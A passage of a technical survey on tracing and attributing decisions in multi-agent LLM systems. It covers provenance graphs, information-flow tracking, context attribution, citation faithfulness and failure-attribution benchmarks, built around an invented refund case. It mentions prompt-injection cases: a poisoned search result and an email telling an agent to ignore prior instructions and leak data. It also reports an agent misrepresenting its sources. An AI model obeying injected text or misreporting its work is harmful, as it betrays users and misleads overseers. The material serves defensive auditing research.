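Computer security has the same problem with information-flow tracking, in which software attaches labels such as "untrusted" to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a tracker that combines the labels of everything a model call receives:

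ℓ(output) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

Here ℓ is an item's label, the x's are the messages and tool descriptions in the call, and ⊔ combines labels. If each label is a set of sources, ⊔ is their union. The rule captures every influence that passes through the context, but it may be too conservative. Labels accumulate as a run goes on, a problem known as label creep. Because a model mixes all its inputs, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating the sources inside it as an open research challenge.

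Keeping text out of the model's context is one way to narrow the graph. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), Fides can hide values from the model and reveal them when needed. A model that has not read a value cannot have acted on its content, so the graph needs no edge from that value to the model's output. But the model cannot reason about a value it has not read. The orchestrator, for example, had to know that the order was 9 days late to compare the delay with the rule.

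Another method estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response cannot depend on the messages left out, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that it is about as useful as the original. The method requires an extra analysis and an extra generation, and the system has to do both before it acts. The orchestrator has already paid the refund based on its full context, so a new response would not explain that payment.

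A separate model can also judge whether an output derives from particular sources. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, which aims to stop agents from leaking private data, ordinary code first finds the records that could have reached an output. A second model then compares these records with the output, looking for a connection, including a paraphrase. A similar check could connect the 7-day sentence to the old policy. It would probably find no connection between the memory note and the payment, because the note could have affected whether the orchestrator paid without adding any words to the payment request.

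*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that tries to detect both sorts of connection after a run has finished. It compares the words and meaning of a source with those of a later action. If it finds no match, it checks whether the action would still have happened without the source. In one example, a poisoned search result changes which tool an agent calls by telling it to send its findings to an outside address before running any code.

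On 400 test scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the connections NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for Fides. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow it is built to detect. NeuroTaint adds about 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and its causal checks average 457 tokens each. This overhead is small, but such a short query to an auditing model is probably weaker evidence than rerunning the whole system. NeuroTaint also relies on access to the agent's intermediate reasoning, which many providers withhold.

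Once the graph has a Derive edge, the investigator can ask specifically where the 7-day rule came from. The backward path runs from the payment to the 7-day sentence, and from there to document 41, the superseded policy. The Use edges at step 4 show that the subagent also received document 87, the current policy. So the search found the right rule, but the subagent left it out. The retailer should remove the old policy from the library and change the subagent's instructions so that it checks dates and reports conflicts.

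### Following a memory from one run to the next

A graph of this run alone stops at the memory note, because the conversations behind the note are in the traces of other runs. To continue, the investigator needs edges between runs. When a run writes to a storage key, *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* connects that write to later reads of the same key. The software logs both operations, so nobody has to infer the link. Connecting the note to the conversations behind it is harder if the system summarised or merged them, and requires a record made when the note was written.

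Cai and colleagues give an example of what happens without such links. On day 1, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and copies the figure into the report. Fides loses the connection because its labels disappear when the first session ends. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the memory and restores them when the agent reads it.

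In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend storing each memory's source, time, writer and revision history, and recording which later steps used it. All the memory systems they reviewed record writes and reads at least partly, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks memories against evidence. They also say that tracking by outside tools does not last beyond a session, which is too pessimistic because one of the tools they include, NeuroTaint, does track across sessions.

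With these records, the retailer can also search forwards. Suppose it decides that the memory note is misleading and wants to find every decision the note touched:

1. Find every run that read the note or a later version of it.
2. In each run, follow the Use and Generate edges forwards to every decision and message.
3. Find any new memories that those runs produced, and repeat the search from each of them.

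In the refund case, the search reaches the request to the subagent, the 7-day sentence, the order lookup, the payment and the message. If the customer rates the refund highly and the system stores that rating as a new memory, the new memory comes from the old one, so the search continues into every run that reads the new memory.

The result will include many decisions that the note did not change, and it will miss any run that the retailer did not record. To find the wrong payments, the retailer can compare each refund on the list with the policy in force at the time, without running an experiment. Finding the payments that the note caused would require testing each one. After the search, the retailer should mark the note as invalid and stop using it, but keep it on record as evidence of why it reviewed those refunds.

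### Three gaps

Wang and colleagues found that existing systems rarely use detailed provenance for more than one or two purposes. Citation checkers link claims to retrieved text but mostly do not cover tools and memory. Information-flow trackers cover tools and memory but often do not record whether the evidence supports a claim. Explaining the refund requires both kinds of record, because an obsolete document supplied the rule and a memory may have prompted the payment.

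The survey also found little reported protection against tampering. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder offers such protection, so this gap is narrower than the survey suggests. Wang and colleagues found their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they warn that something missing from their tables may still exist.

The third gap is in testing, where none of the survey's 25 benchmark entries covers the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action and its repair. The benchmarks that provide correct answers for relations each label only one of the nine. Better benchmarks will be hard to build because a single run can have several defensible graphs. For example, two careful annotators could disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. If a benchmark accepts only one graph as correct, its scores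 partly measure how well the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including scoring each relation separately and giving more weight to edges that all the annotators drew. They also want separate scores for observed and inferred edges, since anyone can check a Use edge against the log, while a Support edge depends on judgement.

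## Finding which inputs drove a single decision

The provenance graph shows that the orchestrator had the customer's question, the memory note, the 7-day sentence and the order record in its context when it issued the refund, but not how much each one mattered. Input attribution scores each part of the context by how much it influenced a single decision. The investigator hides part of the recorded history from the model, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much the probability of the recorded action changes. The tools aren't run again, so the test doesn't issue another refund.

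### Removing parts of the context

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can calculate how likely the model was to write any given text, including the refund call at step 6. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of this probability. A log-probability of 0 means the text was certain, and more negative numbers mean it was less likely.

Leave-one-out removal is the simplest method. For an action a, a context C and a part s of that context:

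score(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

In this invented case, suppose the refund call has a log-probability of −0.1 given the full context and −5.1 without the memory note. The note's score is the difference, 5.0, so the call was about 150 times as likely with the note as without it.

The model must process the full context once and then once more for each part, so 40 sentences take 41 passes. The investigator also needs an interface that returns the probability of a text they supply, which many closed models lack. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes a version that uses less compute by calculating the scores with a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less its scores match those of the original.

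Another way to save passes is to remove many parts at once. The method of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, has four steps:

1. Make 32 or more copies of the context, dropping each sentence from each copy with probability ½.
2. For each copy, find the probability p that the model would give its original response, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
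4. Use the weight of each sentence as its score.

The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if it isn't. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly with k log d, so long contexts cost little more than short ones. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When somebody had planted a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time, although that is an easy test, because an instruction that takes over a response has a very large effect on it.

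Gradient scores take even less computation. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the action's log-probability changes as those numbers change. One forward pass and one backward pass produce scores for every token in the context. But the investigator needs the model's weights and a lot of memory, and Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on some of their longer cases. A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change to a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it. ContextCite generally matched or beat gradient scores when Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared them.

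| Method | Access needed | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a chosen text | One per part, plus one |
| ContextCite | Probability of a chosen text | 32 or more |
| Gradient scores | The model's weights | One forward, one backward |

### Revealing the run one component at a time

These methods treat the context as a pile of sentences, but the history of a run arrived in a particular order. Qian and colleagues use this order in a two-stage method. In the first stage they show the model the beginning of the history and add one component at a time. After each addition they calculate the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

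ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ),  gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is the score of component i. Here is the calculation for the refund call, leaving out the orchestrator's own requests to keep the table short:

| Newest component | Log-probability of the refund call | Probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | −7.1 | 0.08% | n/a |
| Memory note | −4.0 | 1.8% | 3.1 |
| 7-day sentence | −1.0 | 37% | 3.0 |
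| Order record | −0.1 | 90% | 0.9 |

If a real run gave these numbers, the note and the 7-day sentence would have contributed about equally, and the order record much less. Even the gain of 0.9 might have little to do with the 9 days. The log-probability is for the exact text of the call, including the order number and the amount. The order record contains both, so it makes that text easier to predict whether or not the delay mattered. Qian and colleagues suggest that a measure of similarity in meaning could replace the log-probability, but leave this to future work.

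The second stage scores the sentences inside the components with the largest gains. It uses only the history up to and including the component in question, H:

Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H)

Drop is high if the sentence was necessary, and Hold is high if the sentence is enough by itself. The final score is their sum. The term for the full history cancels, which leaves

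Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H without s)

The score therefore compares the call's log-probability given only the sentence with its log-probability given everything except the sentence. The memory note is a single sentence, and its Drop is −4.0 − (−7.1) = 3.1, the same as its gain. If the call has a log-probability of −6.0 given only the note, without even the customer's question, Hold is −2.0 and the total is 1.1. The second stage is more useful for long components. In one of the paper's cases, an agent read an email and then leaked private data, and the method picked out the sentence in the email where the agent was told to ignore its previous instructions.

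In another case, an agent failed to find a report, claimed to have used "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual anyway. Input attribution gave the highest scores to the user's request, which had described the report's findings. This is a good use of the method, because it gives a reason to doubt the agent's account of its sources.

The quantitative evidence is limited to eight cases, all run on one model. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely driven each action. The top-ranked sentence was among those marked 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two items. The human labels also record which sentences looked influential, which may not be the ones that affected the action.

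### The order changes the scores

The gains always add up to the total change in log-probability, here 7.0, but the individual gains depend on the order in which the components are revealed. Suppose the investigator reveals the 7-day sentence before the note, without moving any component within the context. The sentence alone gives little reason to pay, so the log-probability might rise only from −7.1 to −6.5. Revealing the note then raises it to −1.0, as before. The sentence's gain falls from 3.0 to 0.6, and the note's rises from 3.1 to 5.5.

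Neither division is wrong, because the two components work together and whichever is added second gets the credit for their combined effect. Leave-one-out gave the note 5.0 because it measured the note's effect with everything else already present. Shapley values remove this dependence on order by averaging each component's contribution over all possible orders, which takes much more computation.

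Qian and colleagues argue for chronological order, because an agent's tool calls and memory updates depend on what came before them. That is reasonable for a history, but the orchestrator never had to decide about the refund with only the question and the note, because at that point it was about to request the rules. An investigator who reports gains should state the order used and be wary of any ranking that changes when two components switch order.

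### Different questions about the same action

The refund call contains several decisions: to pay at all, to pay this customer and to pay $240. A single list of input scores mixes them together. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes the auditor's question an input to the attribution method. If the auditor asks which rule the orchestrator applied, the source is the 7-day sentence, while the source of the amount is the order record or the customer's message, whichever gave it first.

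The benchmark A³Bench has 1,396 questions about what drove an action in recorded runs from customer service and similar settings. For each question, the labels name one source and the later steps that carried its information to the action. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels and people checked them.

The method is for closed models, where the investigator has only the trace. Three small open models, each with two or three billion parameters, stand in for the model that acted. Each receives the history and a choice between the recorded action and an alternative without the feature being explained. Gradient scores show which parts of the history affect that choice, with extra weight for text that resembles the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with an average of 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. If the three models identify different sources,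 a fourth, slightly larger model picks from their top candidates.

On 1,041 questions held back for testing, this system named the labelled source 64.5% of the time. The best of the frontier models that Liu and colleagues prompted to read the whole trace, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4%. It was no longer among the strongest models by then, so a newer one might well have done better. The averages also hide large differences:

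| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy requirement governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the action come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The small models do badly on values because they tend to choose a later mention of the value instead of its first appearance. In one run, an agent found a ZIP code in a customer's order history and used it twice, and the system identified the first use as the source instead of the order history. Matching identical strings across the trace would probably work better for finding where a value came from.

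Liu and colleagues are explicit that the labels describe the visible history, not what happened inside the model that acted. Someone labelling the refund would name the 7-day sentence as the policy basis even if the orchestrator would have paid without it. On runs where the acting model was open, some small stand-ins found the labelled source more reliably than the acting model did, even though they were worse at reproducing its actions. That result makes more sense if the task is to read a record well than if the labels record the acting model's causes. Reading the record well helps an auditor who wants to follow the paperwork, but it doesn't show a developer which change would have prevented the refund. Some records also have more than one reasonable reading, since reviewers found a plausible alternative source for 17.6% of the questions.

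### Citations

Many systems that retrieve documents also cite them, but the citations don't reliably show which inputs drove the answer, because a passage can support a claim without having produced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model used the document, but correct and unfaithful if the model knew the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed. The reader sees the same text in both cases.

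Many citations fail even the easier test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the web citations of 14 models. For the frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. More searching made this worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

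In a system with several models, a citation can also go wrong whenever one model passes text to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, which writes research reports, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began at the orchestrator. About 31% of those were unsupported claims and the rest were citation mistakes. This kind of check would find no unsupported claim in the refund case, because the old policy supports the 7-day sentence, which supports the message to the customer.

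Faithfulness is harder to measure. Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into another retrieved passage, then ran the model again to see whether the citation moved to that passage. The citation moved in up to 57% of cases. Other papers still quote this figure, but it comes from one model from 2024 and counts only the answers that repeated the original statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and counted all the answers. On questions about Wikipedia articles, 9–15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with about 3% on web text. In one example, a model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead.

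Khan and Bhuyan also showed why such tests need an unedited control. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited those passages 79–90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before the edit, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. They admit that even the lower figures may only reflect a model following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the words really are in the altered passage. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found some evidence for a less innocent explanation. Inside one small model, citing relied heavily on matching names and ran alongside answering.

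Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answered from the retrieved passages or from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the changed fact, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2–15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

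They then tried to detect which claims the model had made from memory, without having it answer again. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. In their edited passages, none of the 35 claims that one model made from memory had its date in the cited passage, so a good checker should have caught them. Leave-one-out removal scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed date with and without the passages. They averaged about 0.79, which is still too unreliable to act on.

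The opposite failure, not citing a passage that affected the answer, may be more common. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) reports a similar test on 418 cited answers that needed more than one document. Only 1.5% of the citations were to passages that made no difference, but 20.7% of the passages that made a difference had no citation. Many of the uncited passages linked one fact to another, and a support check would never flag them because they don't state the answer. The test covered only one model.

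### Redundant text and unnatural contexts

Removal can also give a low score to text that mattered. Suppose the subagent's search had returned two copies of the old policy, and that either copy alone would raise the log-odds of the 7-day sentence by 4. Leave-one-out gives both copies a score of 0, because the other copy is always there. Revealing them in order gives 4 to the first and 0 to the second. ContextCite sometimes drops both, so it gives each copy 2 before LASSO shrinks the weights. This division is sensible, but the linear model then predicts an increase of 5 with both copies present and 1 with neither, instead of 4 and 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the model's predictions against a few random removals that weren't used to fit it, which would reveal such errors. If the investigator suspects duplicates, the easiest solution is to remove them together.

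The duplicate in an agent's history is often text the agent wrote itself. If the orchestrator wrote "the order is 9 days late and refunds are allowed after 7" just before it paid, deleting the subagent's sentence might hardly change the probability of the refund, because the rule would still be in the orchestrator's text. To measure the sentence's full effect, the investigator would have to delete it and rerun the later steps.

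Removing an input can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. In the refund case, deleting the order record leaves a lookup with no result, and the orchestrator would probably repeat the lookup instead of paying. The record would get a high score, mostly because deleting it left the history incomplete.

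More capable models may also detect edits. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave the false date but flagged that the source looked wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. The largest model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. So the test partly measures how believable the edit is.

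Replacing an input with a plausible alternative is usually better than removing it. The investigator could change the subagent's answer to "refunds are allowed after 14 days" and recalculate the probability of the refund call. The history would still read naturally, and the edit would test the effect of the rule missing from the orchestrator's context, which removing text cannot do. If the refund remained likely, deleting the old policy from the library would not have been enough to prevent it.

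## Finding the component and step where a run went wrong

Input attribution starts from a decision the investigator has already chosen to examine, but often people know only that a run ended badly. Failure attribution means identifying the component and step where the run went wrong. That step is called the decisive step. Developers want this information because it tells them which part of the system to repair.

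Someone first has to establish that the run failed. Research benchmarks do this by using questions with known answers. In the refund case, someone would have to compare the payment with the 14-day policy.

### Lists of known failures

An investigator can begin by checking the trace against a list of common failures. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues, is a widely used list for systems with several agents. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its 14 failure modes, which fall into three categories. The last column shows which of them might fit the refund.

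| Category | Failure modes | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the role's instructions; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; missing conditions for stopping | None is clear |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against stated reasoning | The subagent left out the 14-day policy (step 4); the orchestrator paid instead of answering the question (step 6) |
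| Verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks | No component checked that the 7-day rule was in force |

The categories are a reasonable guide to where a developer might add a check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. It also reports that the MAST collection contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labeled by a language model. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages for failure modes have changed between revisions of MAST, so anyone quoting one should name the version.

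MAST's list of failures also suits some systems better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets arise only when agents share one process, not when each agent holds its own context. Teams of agents with separate contexts have failures that MAST doesn't list, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have helped. If an outside vendor ran the policy subagent, the retailer would need to look for both kinds of failure.

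A label identifies a type of failure but doesn't always show where in the run it happened. The MAST collection labels whole runs, so *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its tests of tools that locate failures. A label that is common in failed runs also may not be the cause. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification appeared in 66% of one model's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, with similarly large gaps for two other models. Some of the gap was inevitable, because this label means that an agent approved a wrong output, and a run that approves a wrong final answer has failed by definition.

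*TRAIL* (2025) is a set of traces in the OpenTelemetry format that records where errors occurred, with a taxonomy of reasoning, planning and execution errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) counts 841 errors in TRAIL's 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. Each error has a location, a category, supporting evidence and an impact rating. A developer given this list would still have to work out which errors made the run fail.

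### Scoring runs against a rubric

The fault labels in the airline experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues came from a rubric, a fixed set of questions that a judge answers about every run. GPT-5 read each trace without being told the outcome and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping a consistent picture of the task. Ranking these faults by importance did not show where any single run went wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the labels themselves can show this, because each label refers to events in one trace, but they did not check this against steps that people had marked.

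The paper's best-known result is that state-tracking errors were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The percentages imply that these errors occurred in 10 of 19 failed runs, leaving nine that failed without them, and in 6 of 31 successful runs. The success rate was 37.5% with the errors and 73.5% without them, which the paper describes as the errors reducing the chance of success by 49%.

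"Reducing" is too strong, because the experiment shows only a correlation. Hard tasks could cause both state-tracking errors and failure, and longer runs give an agent more chances to make state-tracking errors and other mistakes. An agent might also lose track of the task because something else has already gone wrong. Although GPT-5 did not receive the outcome, it could often have guessed it from the trace and looked harder for faults in runs that were going badly. To test whether a state-tracking error caused a failure, researchers would need to correct the error in the failed run and see whether the run then succeeded.

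Another row of the same results shows the danger of treating a correlation as a cause. Incorrect tool calls appeared in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones, but this doesn't mean that they help. On a second benchmark, of web tasks, state-tracking errors were slightly less common in failed runs, but only two runs succeeded, so the comparison is almost worthless. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions.

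### Which step was decisive?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive step in terms of what would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by component i at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

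Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This is the definition behind their benchmark, Who&When.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the decisive step differently for their benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake is still recoverable as long as a later component has the job of catching it. So if an agent invents a fact and a verifier approves it two steps later, the decisive step is the verifier's.

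Suppose the retailer had told the orchestrator to confirm that a refund rule is in force before paying. The Who&When definition would still make step 4 the decisive step, because a correct answer from the subagent would presumably have prevented the refund. TraceElephant's definition would make it step 6, where the orchestrator paid without checking. A developer using the Who&When definition would rewrite the subagent's instructions, while one using TraceElephant's would work on the orchestrator.

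The appendix to TraceElephant also states the definition as a formula:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

This gives yet another result, step 6. After step 4, the orchestrator could still have answered the customer's question without paying anything, so failure became inevitable only when the payment went out, whatever the orchestrator's instructions were.

| Definition | Refund case as it stands | With the instruction to check |
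|---|---|---|
| Who&When: earliest mistake whose correction saves the run | Step 4 | Step 4 |
| TraceElephant's main text: point where recovery is missed | Step 4 | Step 6 |
| TraceElephant's formula: no continuation can succeed | Step 6 | Step 6 |

A language model chooses its actions partly at random, so a run can nearly always still succeed until the system does something irreversible or runs out of time. The formula, read literally, would therefore put most decisive steps near the end. The annotators probably did not read it that way, because most of the steps they marked as decisive came early in two of the three systems they studied.

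The Who&When definition has a different weakness. It depends on what counts as a mistake. At step 2, the orchestrator asked for the refund rules, although the customer had only asked where the order was. If it had looked up the order instead, it might never have paid. An annotator who considers the request a mistake would choose step 2, and one who considers it sensible preparation would choose step 4.

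Bi and colleagues describe a real run from Who&When with the same problem. The benchmark places the error at the fourth step of the log, where a web-browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting any information from it. They consider this a normal stage of a search. Much later, the agent got stuck in a loop, clicking the same page, and the run ended when a content filter blocked one of the orchestrator's model calls. Bi and colleagues regard the loop as more decisive than the search. Their tool, AgentScope, selects the failure whose effects best explain the outcome, so an answer that meets this standard can still be wrong according to the benchmark's label.

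### The 2025 results

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches, files and calculation. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, and they have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and they have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

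Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for language models to find the same steps: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. GPT-4o named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once (53.5%), and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time (14.2%).

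Those two figures come from different methods, and each is an average over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the question. Choosing steps at random would have scored 19.1% on short runs and 4.2% on long ones, or 11.6% on average, so 14.2% was only 2.6 percentage points better than guessing.

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) still cites the averages, reporting that the benchmark's own model judges reached at most 0.14. But even in 2025, GPT-4o found 25.5% of the steps where short runs went wrong when it had the correct answer. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are best treated as historical.

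### What newer models can do

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five frontier models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the faulty step on short runs, with 52.4% accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best on long runs, with 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent at fault, with 66.7% on short runs and 82.1% on long runs. Some of these models had stronger successors by the end of the year, so the current figures may be higher.

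The test sets are small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but all the percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of each set. If those sizes are right, the best scores are 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. Two other models found 10 of the 28, so which model ranks first there depends on a single run. With 11 out of 28, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 58%.

In Zheng and colleagues' table, the best of seven small models found 10.7% of the steps where long runs went wrong, about a quarter of what Opus 4.8 found with the same kind of prompt. This casts doubt on the paper's claims that frontier models have a modest lead on long runs and that bigger models alone won't solve the problem.

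Other recent methods give the model more structure. AgentScope turns the trace into a graph, asks a model separate questions about ten kinds of failure, then picks one of the failures it finds. Bi and colleagues report accuracy of up to 77.8% on the short runs, but this counts any answer within three steps of the label as correct. In a run of nine steps, an answer in the middle would be correct for seven of the nine possible labels. AgentScope's best accuracy at naming the exact step on short runs was 38.1%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a further improvement over the methods it compares, all of which were much better at naming the agent than the step.

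Cha and colleagues looked for faulty steps without a language model, by training a small statistical model on features such as a step's position, its length and signs of an error in its text. It found 36.5% of the faulty steps in short runs and 24.1% in long ones. Choosing the longest step in the log found 19.0% in long runs, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
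|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Longest step (Cha and colleagues) | 18% | 19% |
| Trained on step features, no language model (Cha and colleagues) | 37% | 24% |
| AgentScope with DeepSeek-V3.2 (Bi and colleagues) | 37–38% | 24–26% |
| Best frontier model (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 39% |

The rows use different subsets of the runs and different conditions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the first row and the last is too large to dismiss.

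### Do models know more than they report?

Zheng and colleagues also tried to identify the decisive step from the activations of seven small open models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Zheng and colleagues used labelled runs to train probes, which are simple classifiers, to score how likely each step was to be the decisive one. In new runs, each probe picked the highest-scoring step. For the largest model, the best prompt found 14% of the decisive steps in short runs and 7% in long ones, while the probe found 48% and 29%. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

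To close this gap, they identified attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that tended to focus on the decisive step. They then pushed the model's answer towards the step those heads focused on, which raised the largest model's score on short runs to 30%.

The measured gap is real, but "knows" may be the wrong word, because the probes had learned from the benchmark's labels and the prompted models had not. Cha and colleagues could predict many of those labels from position, length and wording alone. Their method, which used no language model, found 24% of the faulty steps in long runs, while the probes found 18–29% across the seven models. On short runs most of the probes did better than that simple method, so they may have picked up something more. Researchers would need to train both on the same runs and compare them to find out. The adjustment to the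 attention heads has the same problem, because Zheng and colleagues used the labels to decide which heads to rely on. They also did not probe any frontier models.

### What the judge can read

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full text it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the decisive step from such a log.

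TraceElephant measures how much this matters, using the 220 runs that failed out of 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, produced 85 of the failed runs; Magentic-One produced 91; and SWE-Agent, a single model with programming tools, produced 44. A proxy between each system and its models recorded every input and output. The traces also include the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

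Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. The paper also describes dividing the traces among them, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled independently.

GPT-4o then searched the traces, with tools for listing all the outputs and opening individual steps. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the record missing:

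| What GPT-4o could read | Component correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper describes the difference between 0.30 and 0.17 as 76%, which is the gain from adding the missing text. Measured as a loss, it is 43%. The absolute scores are out of date because the judge was GPT-4o, but the comparison is still useful because the same model read every version. A stronger model might guess better from a partial record, but it couldn't read a policy that nobody had recorded. This gives the retailer a practical reason to turn on input recording, which OpenTelemetry leaves off by default.

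These results came from a judge that also had the correct answer to the task or, for programming tasks, the test results. Without this information, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The equivalent in the refund case would be telling the judge that the customer should not have received any money.

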